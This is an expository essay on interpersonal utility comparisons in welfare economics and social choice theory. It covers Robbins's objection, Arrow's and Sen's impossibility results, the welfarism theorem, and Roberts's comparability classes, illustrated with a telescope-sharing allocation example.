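# Interpersonal comparisons of utility and the welfare of agents with different valuation distributions

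## What does it mean to compare one person's utility with another's?

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a statement that compares one person's well-being, or gain in well-being, with another's. Examples are "The operation would do Ann more good than it would do Ben" and "Ben is worse off than Ann". People make such statements every day, and governments rely on them when they tax one group to pay for something another group uses. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what these statements mean and what evidence could support them. The dispute belongs to welfare economics, which ranks policies by how well off they leave people, and to social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's preferences or interests into one ranking.

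Comparing utilities also matters to anyone who has to share out something scarce, such as time on a scientific instrument or places on a university course, without charging for it. Economists call the rules for this an allocation mechanism. If all the users' needs follow the same statistical pattern, a designer can often call a mechanism efficient without asking whose gain counts for how much. If the patterns differ, there are many efficient allocations, and someone has to choose among them.

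### Utility and Pareto efficiency

A preference is one person's ranking of outcomes. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A utility function represents her preferences by giving higher numbers to outcomes she prefers, such as 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. If only the order of the numbers matters, 100, 2 and 1 represent her preferences equally well, and the utility is called ordinal.

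Cardinal utility carries more information than ordinal utility because it allows comparisons of differences within one person. The usual way to measure it is through choices under risk. Suppose Ann is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a coin toss that brings tea or water. The expected utility of the toss is found by multiplying the utility of each result by its probability and adding up the products. Coffee must have the same utility as the toss, so it lies exactly halfway between tea and water. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water still fit Ann, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, but 100, 2 and 1 no longer do.

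Ann's numbers are still not unique. The numbers 30, 20 and 10 represent her choices just as well, and so do 33, 23 and 13. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, state the general rule that cardinal utilities are unique up to increasing affine transformations. This means we can multiply all of a person's numbers by one positive constant, and add another constant to all of them, without changing what they represent. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, each with its own unit and zero.

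If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and leave Ben's alone, Ann still picks tea over coffee and is still indifferent about the coin toss. None of her possible choices would change. An observer who knew what Ann and Ben would choose in every possible situation could therefore write down a utility scale for each of them, but could not tell how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's.

W. S. Jevons (1871), in *The Theory of Political Economy*, allowed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody would ever find out if the ratio were the same in all directions. If Ann were unusually sensitive to tea alone, an observer would notice, because she would give up more of other things to get it. Jevons thought that people's decisions could measure their feelings, much as the swing of a pendulum measures gravity, and doubted only that feelings could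 be compared between minds. He believed that economics could manage without such comparisons, since a motive in one mind competes only with other motives in the same mind.

Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote J. R. Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, who in 1934 credited the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with proving that observable conduct yields a scale of preferences but not a unique utility function. On that view, ordinary choices do not determine even the size of Ann's own gains, let alone their size relative to Ben's. Choices under risk do determine the size of Ann's own gains, but not how they compare with Ben's.

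Pareto efficiency is a standard for judging social outcomes that does not require comparing one person's utility with another's. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. If Ann has coffee, Ben has tea, and each would prefer the other's drink, then a swap is a Pareto improvement and the original allocation was inefficient. If people do not yet know what they will want, economists can apply the same test to their expected utilities, which they call "ex ante" efficiency. Both versions use only each person's own ranking, so multiplying Ann's utility numbers by ten does not change the result.

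Because the Pareto test does not compare one person's utility with another's, it often cannot rank two outcomes. If Ann and Ben both want the only cup of tea, giving it to either of them is Pareto efficient.

### Robbins's objection

Around 1930 many English economists thought they could show scientifically that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total utility, provided the transfer does not reduce production. They reasoned that an extra pound is worth less to a person the more income he has, so it must be worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Lionel Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted that economists could compare the order in which two people rank things. But he denied that the declining value of extra pounds to one person shows how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

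Robbins supported this with two imaginary disagreements. Suppose two observers differ over whether A prefers one good to another at given prices. They can ask A, or if they distrust the answer, offer A the choice and watch. Suppose instead that they differ over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Asking does not help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins added that testing their blood would measure their blood, not their satisfaction.

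Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get "ten times as much satisfaction" from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins thought one could call the claim hateful and point to the strife it would cause, but could not refute it. Nor could its opponents prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, which Western democracies merely assume in public finance, much as their courts assume equal responsibility. The example is hard to dismiss because multiplying a person's utility by ten changes none of their choices.

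Robbins concluded that the comparison was "essentially normative" and had no place in pure science. He also thought that even if someone showed that a policy raised total satisfaction, saying that society ought to raise it would require a further judgement.

Many of Robbins's colleagues objected, and Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* traces the dispute through the 1930s. T. W. Hutchison argued in 1938 that one could define the comparison scientifically, by observing how different people react to the same stimuli. This definition works only if someone first decides that equal reactions count as equal satisfaction, and Robbins's blood test was meant to challenge that decision. Roy Harrod complained the same year that taking Robbins at his word would leave the economist as adviser "completely stultified". Harrod granted that comparisons between people were vague, and thought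 the remedy was caution and common sense.

Harrod's complaint has force because nearly every real policy hurts somebody, so an economist who may recommend only Pareto improvements will have very little to recommend. A new railway line, for example, shortens some people's journeys to work but disturbs people who live beside the track.

Robbins replied in 1938 that he had never wanted economists to keep quiet. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length to counter the common belief that he wanted to ban comparisons. According to the article, he called his own politics a "provisional utilitarianism" and found it morally revolting, in most cases, to leave out the assumption that people count equally. He asked only that economists make their assumption explicit by saying that if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, then the policy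 raises social welfare. He wrote that the justification for this assumption was "more ethical than scientific". By this stage the two sides were closer than their tone suggests. Both meant to go on comparing people's gains, but they disagreed about whether the result could carry the authority of science.

Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks, both from Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, tried to avoid interpersonal comparisons. In 1939 they proposed that a policy is advisable if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor thought that whether the gainers should actually pay was a political question. Scarantino recounts two objections to this test. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one state to another can pass it, and so can the move back. I. M. D. Little added in 1950 that recommending a policy because its gainers *could* pay is already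 a value judgement. If they do pay, the outcome is a Pareto improvement and the new principle is unnecessary. If they do not, the economist who recommends the policy has accepted some people's losses for the sake of others' gains.

Welfare economics can avoid comparing people only while it limits itself to Pareto improvements. Anyone who wants a complete ranking that gives weight to everybody's interests more or less has to compare them, a claim that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 makes precise. The question of what kind of comparison to assume remains open, and Kevin Roberts was among those who later classified the possibilities.

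*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) reports a broad consensus that any systematic method of comparing people's utilities needs normative judgements from outside the standard theory. Its motto comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who observed in 1957 that we seem to have no "outside thing" that two people could both measure in order to relate their units. Sometimes a good can serve as this common yardstick, if each person's utility rises by one unit for every extra unit of the good, whatever else that person has. Money often plays this part in economic models. It gives the two scales a shared unit, but it is an imperfect yardstick because a rich person may pay more than a poor one for something they need equally.

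### Sharing one item without money

Some allocation problems have to be solved without money. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, study one in which several research groups share a large telescope that only one of them can use at a time. Interesting events appear without warning and do not last, so a group that cannot use the telescope when one occurs loses that observation and can only hope for another.

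In the simplest version of the model, a principal (the body that runs the telescope) allocates one item in each of a fixed number of rounds. At the start of each round, every agent draws a new value for having the item in that round. Each agent draws from a valuation distribution, a list of possible values with their probabilities, which stays the same over time but may differ between agents. The draws are independent across agents and rounds. Each agent knows its own value, but the principal does not. No money changes hands. A port that admitted one haulage firm to a priority lane each hour, free of charge, would also fit this model.

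Taking strict turns is simple and even-handed, but Banerjee and colleagues show that it can allocate an item badly. If ten agents each need the item in a random one round out of ten, strict turns give it to an agent who needs it only 10 per cent of the time, although at least one agent needs it in about 65 per cent of rounds. To respond to the agents' values, the principal could ask for them, but agents who pay nothing have an incentive to exaggerate. Even if the reports were honest, Banerjee and colleagues note, there is "no relative scale" on which to compare them.

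Many mechanisms of this type give agents artificial credits to bid for the item. These credits do not provide a common unit for comparing utility across agents. Agents value credits only as a means of getting the item, so how much a credit is worth to an agent depends on that agent's needs and remaining budget.

An example with two agents shows the difficulty. Agent A values the item at 1 or 3, each with probability ½, and values a round without it at 0. These values mean that A would give up the item in three low-value rounds to have it in one high-value round. Agent B also gets 0 without the item, and there are three versions of B's distribution. As a baseline, the principal tosses a fair coin in every round and gives the item to the winner. Each agent then gets half of its average value per round.

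| | A's value | B's value | Expected utility per round under a coin toss (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 1 or 3, each with probability ½ | 1 or 3, each with probability ½ | (1, 1) |
| Case II | 1 or 3, each with probability ½ | 10 or 30, each with probability ½ | (1, 10) |
| Case III | 1 or 3, each with probability ½ | 1 with probability ¾, 5 with probability ¼ | (1, 1) |

In Case I the agents are alike in every respect that the model records. Case II multiplies B's values by ten but, as with Ann's tea, this doesn't change B's choices. B would still trade three low-value rounds for one high-value round, and B's best strategy is the same as in Case I under any rules the principal might adopt. Perhaps B's research matters ten times as much to B as A's does to A, or perhaps B only reports on a different scale, as a Fahrenheit thermometer shows a bigger number than a Celsius one. The agents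 would behave identically either way, so a principal who treats the result (1, 10) as lopsided has already assumed something about how the two scales relate.

Case III differs from Case I in a way that no change of unit can remove. B's high value is five times its low value, while A's is only three times, and B's high value occurs half as often. B would give up five low-value rounds for one high-value round, which an observer could see in B's choices. The two averages are still equal, since A's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 and B's is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2, so the coin toss again yields (1, 1), as it does for two identical agents. This equality depends on the unit used for B's values, because multiplying them by ten would raise B's average to 20 without changing B's behaviour.

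## Why can individual preferences not settle which allocation is best?

Suppose the telescope's principal knew exactly how each agent ranks every possible way of sharing out the rounds. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, any rule that combines these rankings into one overall ranking must violate at least one of four conditions, each of which seems mild by itself.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting over individual preferences does not always identify a best allocation. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, recalls an example that Condorcet published in 1785. Person 1 prefers x to y and y to z, person 2 prefers y to z and z to x, and person 3 prefers z to x and x to y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whichever outcome society picks, a majority would prefer another.

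Other voting methods get round this example and come to grief on others. Arrow stopped testing methods one at a time and asked what any method could achieve. His social welfare function is a rule that takes everybody's ranking of the outcomes and returns a single social ranking, which must cover every pair of outcomes and must not run in circles. He imposed four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking whatever the individual rankings happen to be.
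- Independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Pareto: if everybody prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's.

Arrow proved that when two or more people face at least three outcomes, no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting violates the unrestricted domain condition because it gives no ranking for Condorcet's three people.

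Roberts notes that theorists can do without imaginary preferences if there are enough outcomes and the real preferences over them vary enough. This matters for a principal who deals with two particular agents and may find unrestricted domain excessive because they don't care how the rule would treat imaginary agents.

### Sen's social welfare functional

Arrow's rule takes only a set of rankings as input, so it can't account for how strongly anyone cares. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with a profile, which is a list of utility functions, one for each person. A social welfare functional takes a profile and returns a social ranking of the outcomes.

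Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. Independence now means that if two profiles give each person the same utility at x and the same utility at y, society ranks x and y the same way under both. This is much weaker than Arrow's version, where only the order of each person's two utilities matters. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, splits Arrow's condition into independence in Sen's sense and the assumption that utility numbers carry no information beyond each person's own ranking.

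Some features of utility numbers, such as the choice of unit, may also be meaningless. Sen handled this with invariance conditions, which specify the changes to the numbers that must not affect the social ranking. Under non-comparability, the social ranking must stay the same when anyone's unit or zero point changes independently of everyone else's. In the telescope example, the principal's ranking would have to be the same in Case I and in Case II, where B's values are ten times larger.

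Ruling out comparisons between people still leaves information about the strength of each person's own preferences, such as A's willingness to trade three low-value rounds for one high-value round. This extra information doesn't help. Sen, quoted in Baccelli (2022), *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". He proved that unrestricted domain, independence, the Pareto condition and non-dictatorship remain incompatible when utility is cardinal but non-comparable.

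Independence makes the intensities useless. As Roberts points out, comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three outcomes. For example, saying that coffee lies halfway between water and tea for Ann requires her utilities for all three. When society ranks tea against coffee, however, independence lets it use only her utilities for those two, say 3 for tea and 2 for coffee. Multiplying both by 98 and subtracting 194 turns them into 100 and 2. A change of unit and zero can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order, so the pair shows only that Ann prefers tea, which Arrow's rule already used. Her utility for water would show how much she prefers tea, but independence rules out using it.

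The same is true of the telescope. A's ratio of three to one is defined by three outcomes: a high-value round with the item, a low-value round with the item, and a round without it. A principal who ranks two complete schedules under independence has only one expected utility from A for each schedule, and no third outcome to measure the difference against.

Fleurbaey objects to imposing non-comparability merely because data are missing. He imagines a utilitarian planner, who wants to maximise total utility but can find out only people's levels of utility, not the sizes of their gains. The planner has no reason to switch to whatever principle the available data support, and it would be more consistent to stay utilitarian and look for better data. By this argument, an invariance condition should exclude only ethically irrelevant information. That seems right as advice, but more data on the agents'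 choices wouldn't help the telescope's principal tell Case I from Case II.

### When only the utility numbers matter

The impossibility has a short proof for two people that relies on the welfarism theorem, which shows that the social ranking depends only on utility numbers. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) and Sen (1977) proved this theorem. It assumes unrestricted domain, independence, and Pareto indifference, which requires society to rank x and y equal if each person has the same utility at both.

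The pair (1, 10) means that an outcome gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 10. By the theorem, if a social welfare functional satisfies the three conditions, a single ranking of such pairs (or longer lists, for more people) determines every social ranking. Society ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the utilities at x rank at least as high as the utilities at y.

In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) give a proof that extends society's ranking of one pair of outcomes to another pair. Suppose that in some profile, x yields utilities (0, 1), y yields (1, 0), and society ranks x above y. In a second profile, two other outcomes x′ and y′ yield (0, 1) and (1, 0) respectively. We want to show that society ranks x′ above y′. Take an outcome r that is neither y nor y′, and consider three more profiles.

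1. Both x and r yield (0, 1), and y yields (1, 0). By independence x is still above y. By Pareto indifference r is level with x, so r is above y.
2. Now r yields (0, 1), and both y and y′ yield (1, 0). By independence r is above y. Since y′ is level with y, r is above y′.
3. Now r and x′ yield (0, 1), and y′ yields (1, 0). By independence r is above y′. Since x′ is level with r, x′ is above y′.

Independence then implies that this last ranking also holds in the second profile. The proof needs unrestricted domain because the rule must produce a ranking for every profile used in the proof.

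This conclusion is strong, though its premises look modest. The fact that one research group built the telescope, or has waited a year for its turn, can affect the ranking only if it affects the utility numbers. D'Aspremont and Gevers stress that these numbers need not measure satisfaction. They could represent life expectancy or the range of a person's opportunities, and the theorem would still hold.

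Arrow did not assume Pareto indifference. His Pareto condition applies only when everybody strictly prefers one outcome, so it leaves open what society should do when everyone is indifferent. In 1980 Kevin Roberts proposed a version of the theorem that replaces Pareto indifference with Arrow's condition and a technical requirement called weak continuity. He concluded that there is a continuous function W of people's utilities, which increases when everyone's utility increases, such that society ranks y above z whenever W is higher at y than at z.

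The converse does not hold, because society may prefer y to z even when W is equal at both. For example, a rule might rank outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, break ties by the utility of the next worst-off, and so on. W is then the lowest utility, and it determines the ranking of any two outcomes that don't tie on it.

Hammond (2020), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found that weak continuity is too weak for Roberts's conclusion. The requirement is that, for any profile and any margin however small, there is another profile with the same social ranking in which everyone's utility at every outcome is lower by some positive amount within that margin. Hammond's counterexample is a way of scoring the utilities v₁ and v₂ of two people:

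- If v₁ + v₂ is zero or less, the score is v₁ + v₂.
- If v₁ + 2v₂ and 2v₁ + v₂ are both positive, the score is 1 plus the smaller of them.
- In the remaining cases a smooth formula gives scores above 0 and up to 1.

The pair (0, 0) scores 0. If both people have the same positive utility t, the score is 1 + 3t, so the score jumps by 1 as soon as both utilities rise above zero. The smooth formula gives (−2, 3) a score of about 0.26, which ranks it above (0, 0) but below (t, t) for every positive t. Because (t, t) can be arbitrarily close to (0, 0) while ranking above (−2, 3), a continuous W would have to give (−2, 3) and (0, 0) the same value. By the same reasoning, W would have to give (−1.9, 3.1) that value too. But both people are better off at (−1.9, 3.1) than at (−2, 3), so W should be higher there, and no such W exists.

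Hammond's scores nevertheless satisfy weak continuity, because it lets the reductions in utility shrink towards zero near the jump. Hammond's repair, pairwise continuity, rules this out by fixing a minimum reduction in advance. For every margin, there must be one positive minimum that works for all profiles and all pairs of outcomes. Whenever society ranks x above y, there must be another profile where society still ranks x above y, even though everyone's utility at x has fallen by more than the minimum and nobody's utility at y has fallen by as much as the margin.

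Roberts's theorem holds with this condition. The condition is met automatically if adding the same constant to everybody's utility leaves the social ranking unchanged, which is true for five of the six kinds of comparability Roberts considered, including non-comparability. The impossibility results did not depend on the flaw.

### A proof for two people

Now assume welfarism, non-comparability and the Pareto condition, and let A and B be the only people. The argument depends on how society ranks the utility pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0). These can represent giving a single contested round to B or to A, with each agent's utility on its own scale.

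Suppose first that (0, 1) ranks above (1, 0). Take any other pair of outcomes on which A and B disagree, such as (1, 30) and (3, 10), where B prefers the first and A the second. Doubling A's numbers and adding 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 3. Multiplying B's numbers by 20 and adding 10 turns 0 into 10 and 1 into 30. Together, these changes of scale turn (0, 1) into (1, 30) and (1, 0) into (3, 10). Under non-comparability they cannot affect the ranking, so (1, 30) ranks above (3, 10).

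The argument does not depend on those numbers. Suppose B prefers x and A prefers y. Multiplying A's numbers in (0, 1) and (1, 0) by A's gain from having y instead of x, then adding A's utility at x, gives A's utilities at x and y. Multiplying B's numbers by B's gain from having x instead of y, then adding B's utility at y, gives B's utilities at x and y. B therefore wins every conflict, including one between (0, 0.001) and (1000, 0).

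B's preference also decides the ranking when A is indifferent. For example, (5, 2) ranks above (6, 1) because B wins conflicts, and (6, 1) ranks above (5, 0) because both agents prefer it, so (5, 2) ranks above (5, 0). When the agents agree, the ranking matches B's preference by the Pareto condition. So B is a dictator. If (1, 0) ranks above (0, 1) instead, the same argument makes A the dictator.

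That leaves a tie between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is what a principal who wanted to treat the agents alike would choose. Halving A's numbers and adding 0.5, while doubling B's, leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 2), so (0.5, 2) must also tie with (1, 0). Then (0, 1) and (0.5, 2) must tie with each other. But A and B are both better off at (0.5, 2) than at (0, 1), so by the Pareto condition (0.5, 2) ranks strictly higher, which is a contradiction.

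D'Aspremont and Gevers prove a result that holds for any number of people. Suppose society's ranking treats people alike, so that swapping their utilities makes no difference, and each person's unit and zero of utility are arbitrary. Then society must rank all lists of utilities equal, whatever anybody gains or loses.

Suppose A would gain 3 from a round and B would gain 1, so the sum of utilities favours A. If we multiply B's values by ten, B would gain 10 and the sum favours B. Under non-comparability, this rescaling must not change the verdict, but it can if the sum puts a positive weight on each person's utility. A weighted sum meets the condition only if it gives zero weight to everyone but one person.

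### Are comparisons the only way out?

Arrow was the first to conclude that, without interpersonal comparisons, any satisfactory method of deriving social preferences from a wide range of individual preferences is "either imposed or dictatorial". Many social choice theorists in the 1970s agreed. Baccelli calls this the necessity claim and counters it with two rules that use no comparability assumption, have no dictator and satisfy the Pareto condition.

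The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, gives an outcome one point each time a person ranks it above another outcome, and adds up the points. Condorcet's three people give x, y and z three points each, so the result is a tie instead of a circle. The count uses only rankings, so the units used to measure each person's utility don't affect it.

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's cardinal utilities so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up the rescaled utilities for each outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben must share one pot of tea, coffee or water. As before, Ann's utilities are 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water. Ben's are 6 for tea, 8 for coffee and either 0 or 5 for water.

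| | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled, if water is 0 | Ben, rescaled, if water is 5 | Total if water is 0 | Total if water is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Coffee | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tea wins if Ben detests water and coffee wins if he merely dislikes it, even though everyone's utilities for tea and coffee are the same in both cases. If water were not an option, tea and coffee would tie at 1 each. Arrow objected that under this rule, adding an outcome that everybody thinks worst can change the ranking of the top outcomes. One can also see this as a virtue, because Ben's view of water is evidence of how much the difference between tea and coffee matters to him.

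The Borda count has a more serious defect. D'Aspremont and Gevers consider three selfish people with equal claims to a cake, where the first gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. Moving from (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), for example, benefits two of the three people, so the Borda count favors it, and it favors further cuts to the smallest share for the same reason. They think the method may be decent for political decisions but is a "nonstarter" for judging whether outcomes are fair.

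Fleurbaey argues that independence deserves much of the blame for Arrow's result. In his example Ann and Brian divide two goods, and an observer has to compare two allocations:

| | Allocation x | Allocation y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's bundle | (4, 6) | (5, 7) |
| Brian's bundle | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Ann's utility | 20 | 24 |
| Brian's utility | 24 | 20 |

Judged by utilities alone, x and y are mirror images, so the observer should rank them equally. Now suppose that both people value a unit of the second good as much as three units of the first. Measured in units of the first good, each bundle in x is worth 22, and neither person would want to swap. In y, Ann's bundle is worth 26 and Brian's is worth 18, so he would much rather have hers. If instead a unit of the first good is worth three of the second, the two bundles in y are equally good, and in x Ann envies Brian. Fleurbaey chooses the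 utility functions so that the figures in the table are the same with either set of tastes. Independence therefore requires the same ranking of x and y in both cases, although x seems fairer in the first and y in the second.

The example does not refute independence outright. Fleurbaey grants that it would be safe to ignore other information if the utility numbers already captured everything that matters about people's situations. But ordinary measures of satisfaction don't do that, and the theory does not show how to find a measure that does.

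His wider proposal is to treat all these conditions as limits on information. For any two outcomes one specifies which facts the ranking may use, and two situations that agree on those facts must get the same ranking. Non-comparability, independence and Pareto indifference each remove some facts, and so does a ban on taking account of what is feasible. Arrow's conditions together remove so much that only a dictator's preferences are left to go on. Fleurbaey concludes that a ranking that respects Pareto indifference and avoids Arrow's impossibility cannot ignore all of the following:

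- how people's utility numbers compare, beyond each person's own ranking
- people's preferences about outcomes that are not feasible
- which outcomes are feasible

The Borda count gives an option one point for each outcome that a person ranks below it, so the result depends on which outcomes are counted. If only feasible outcomes count, the ranking of x and y may change when some other option becomes unavailable. If every conceivable outcome counts, the ranking depends on people's preferences over outcomes that could never happen.

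Fleurbaey favours a kind of rule that Elisha Pazner suggested in 1979. Each person names the fraction of society's total resources that would be just as good as what he or she has now. If there are ten apples and ten loaves, and someone with eight apples and one loaf would be equally happy with four of each, that person scores 0.4. Society then tries to raise the lowest score. The score needs no unit of utility, since it depends only on which bundles a person finds equally good. But the rule violates independence, because the four apples and four loaves are a third outcome, beyond the two being compared. Fleurbaey insists that the score measures resources, as valued by the person who has them, and not satisfaction.

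So interpersonal comparisons of utility, in the ordinary sense, are not strictly necessary. Baccelli accepts this but thinks it is misleading to conclude that we can either compare people or drop independence, because each of these rules compares people in some respect. Relative utilitarianism compares where tea falls between the worst and best outcomes for Ann and for Ben. That position does not depend on the units of their utilities, so comparing it across people requires no assumption about units. The Borda count compares how many outcomes each person ranks lower. These comparisons need more than two outcomes, so independence rules them out, and dropping independence is a way of allowing them. Baccelli points out that Arrow wrote in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives might be useful for making such comparisons.

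Baccelli also shows that one can escape without either dropping independence or assuming comparability. Suppose that everybody's utility is positive and has a fixed, meaningful zero, while each person's unit remains arbitrary. Society can then rank outcomes by the product of people's utilities. If A and B have utilities (1, 4) in one outcome and (3, 1) in another, the products are 4 and 3, so the first outcome ranks higher. Changing B's unit so that B's utilities are ten times larger gives products of 40 and 30, which leaves the order the same. The zero must be fixed because adding 10 to B's original utilities gives products of 14 and 33, which reverses the order.

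Baccelli's revised necessity claim is that social choice without a dictator must rest on interpersonal comparisons of either welfare or other personal data, such as ranks or resources. Welfare comparisons here include comparisons of levels, gains and, as in relative utilitarianism, ratios. On this view, Arrow's theorem means that avoiding a dictator requires at least one of these two kinds of comparison.

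Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond anticipated a claim of this sort in 2004 and doubted that it was "very profound", since even choosing a dictator means comparing something. Baccelli replies that the ban on dictators already excludes comparisons based only on people's names, and that the remaining comparisons are informative. The argument covers most but not all of the rules that drop independence, and excludes some based on market prices, for instance. Baccelli also describes the proposal as a change of emphasis, and the two sides don't disagree about which rules satisfy which conditions.

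A principal running a telescope might score outcomes for A and B by rank, or by position between each agent's worst and best outcomes, and report that the method never compares their utilities. By Baccelli's account, the principal has compared them in another respect, and still has to justify to B why a score of 0.75 for A should count as much as 0.75 for B.

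## Which comparisons did Roberts (1980) distinguish, and what does each one allow?

If choosing among efficient allocations requires some comparison between people, the kind of comparison matters, because "B would gain more than A would lose" and "B is already better off than A" can support opposite decisions. Kevin Roberts worked out what each kind allows in two 1980 papers in the *Review of Economic Studies*. *Possibility Theorems with Interpersonally Comparable Welfare Levels* deals with judgements about who is better off. *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* covers six assumptions about comparability in a single framework and contains the weak welfarism theorem that Hammond later repaired.

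In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) used Sen's invariance conditions to derive two rules, one that adds up utilities and one that gives priority to the worst off. Both rules satisfy the same conditions of efficiency and equal treatment, and they differ only in the comparisons they need. D'Aspremont and Gevers left open which other rules are possible when both levels and gains can be compared, and Roberts gave a general formula for that case. He also described the rules that use only levels, dropping d'Aspremont and Gevers' requirement that people be treated alike.

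### How a change of numbers expresses a comparison

In Case III of the telescope example, A values a round at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and B values it at 1 with probability ¾ and at 5 with probability ¼. In eight rounds, on average, both values are high once, only A's is high three times, only B's is high once, and neither is high three times. Schedule P gives B the rounds when B's value is high and gives A all the others. Schedule Q is the same except that B also gets the rounds when neither value is high. Over eight rounds, P yields expected utilities of (12, 10) and Q yields (9, 13), so moving from P to Q lowers A's expected utility by 3 and raises B's by 3.

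Which schedule is better depends on what these numbers mean. The table applies two rules, the sum of the two utilities and the lower utility, before and after some changes to the numbers.

| Change | P | Q | Higher sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 10) | (9, 13) | Tie, 22 each | P, 10 against 9 |
| Subtract 5 from B's numbers | (12, 5) | (9, 8) | Tie, 17 each | Q, 8 against 5 |
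| Square all the numbers | (144, 100) | (81, 169) | Q, 250 against 244 | P, 100 against 81 |
| Halve B's numbers | (12, 5) | (9, 6.5) | P, 17 against 15.5 | Q, 6.5 against 5 |

Suppose the principal thinks it makes sense to compare A's loss with B's gain, but not to ask which of them is better off. Then B's zero point is arbitrary, and subtracting 5 from all of B's numbers changes nothing about B's actual welfare. The subtraction doesn't affect how the sum ranks the options, but it can change how the minimum ranks them, so this principal can use the sum but not the minimum.

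If the principal can say who is better off but not by how much, the numbers record only an order, which from worst to best is: A under Q, B under P, A under P, B under Q. Squaring all the numbers preserves this order. The minimum still ranks P and Q the same way after squaring, but the sum does not. Halving only B's numbers changes the ranking under both rules, so a principal who sees no connection between A's numbers and B's can use neither.

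An invariance condition requires society to rank the outcomes in the same way whenever two profiles carry the same information. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers explain this using meaningful statements, which stay true under every permitted change to the utility numbers. Two profiles carry the same information if the same meaningful statements hold in both. Permitting more changes leaves fewer meaningful statements. With two people, three outcomes and no ties, there are 36 distinguishable profiles if we can say only how each person ranks the outcomes, and 720 if we can also say who is better off than whom.

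### The six assumptions

Hammond lists the six classes of changes in Roberts's paper. Below, uᵢ is person i's utility, a and b are constants with b positive, and φ is any increasing function. A subscript on a, b or φ means that each person may have a different one.

- Ordinal non-comparability permits changing uᵢ to φᵢ(uᵢ). Only each person's own ranking survives, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Cardinal non-comparability permits changing uᵢ to aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ. We can still say that coffee lies halfway between water and tea for Ann, but nothing about Ann and Ben together.
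- Level comparability permits changing uᵢ to φ(uᵢ), with the same φ for everybody. "Ben is worse off than Ann" survives. The sizes of gains do not, even within one person.
- Unit comparability permits changing uᵢ to aᵢ + buᵢ. "Ann gains more than Ben" survives, because the constants aᵢ drop out of every gain and b multiplies all gains alike. "Ben is worse off than Ann" does not.
- Full comparability permits changing uᵢ to a + buᵢ, with one zero point and one unit for everybody. Comparisons of levels and of gains both survive.
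- Ratio-scale comparability with a common unit permits only changing uᵢ to buᵢ. The zero is now fixed, so "Ann is twice as well off as Ben" has a meaning.

Cardinal and ordinal non-comparability come to the same thing under independence, for the reason that Sen gave.

The 1977 list by d'Aspremont and Gevers had a different sixth member, with a common zero point but a separate unit for each person. This assumption does not let us compare people even with respect to the zero, because a series of permitted changes can shift their zero points by different amounts. For example, if we halve A's numbers, add 1 to everybody's, and then double A's, we raise A's numbers by 2 and B's by 1. Repeating such steps can move the two zero points anywhere. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that the assumption is equivalent to cardinal non-comparability if every profile of utilities is possible. Roberts's list has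 the ratio scale instead, where nobody may move the zero.

### Which rules remain

The next table shows which rules remain under each assumption, given unrestricted domain, independence and the Pareto condition. It ignores ties. For example, P and Q have equal sums, so they tie under unit comparability, and Roberts notes that facts other than utility may then decide between them.

| Assumption | Permitted rules | Effect of further conditions |
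|---|---|---|
| Ordinal or cardinal non-comparability | One person's utility (a dictatorship) | Anonymity leaves no rule |
| Level comparability | The utility of one person in each outcome, who may be picked by name, by rank, or by both | Anonymity: the utility at one fixed rank. Anonymity and an equity condition: the lowest utility (maximin) |
| Unit comparability | A weighted sum, with weights of zero or more | Anonymity: the plain sum |
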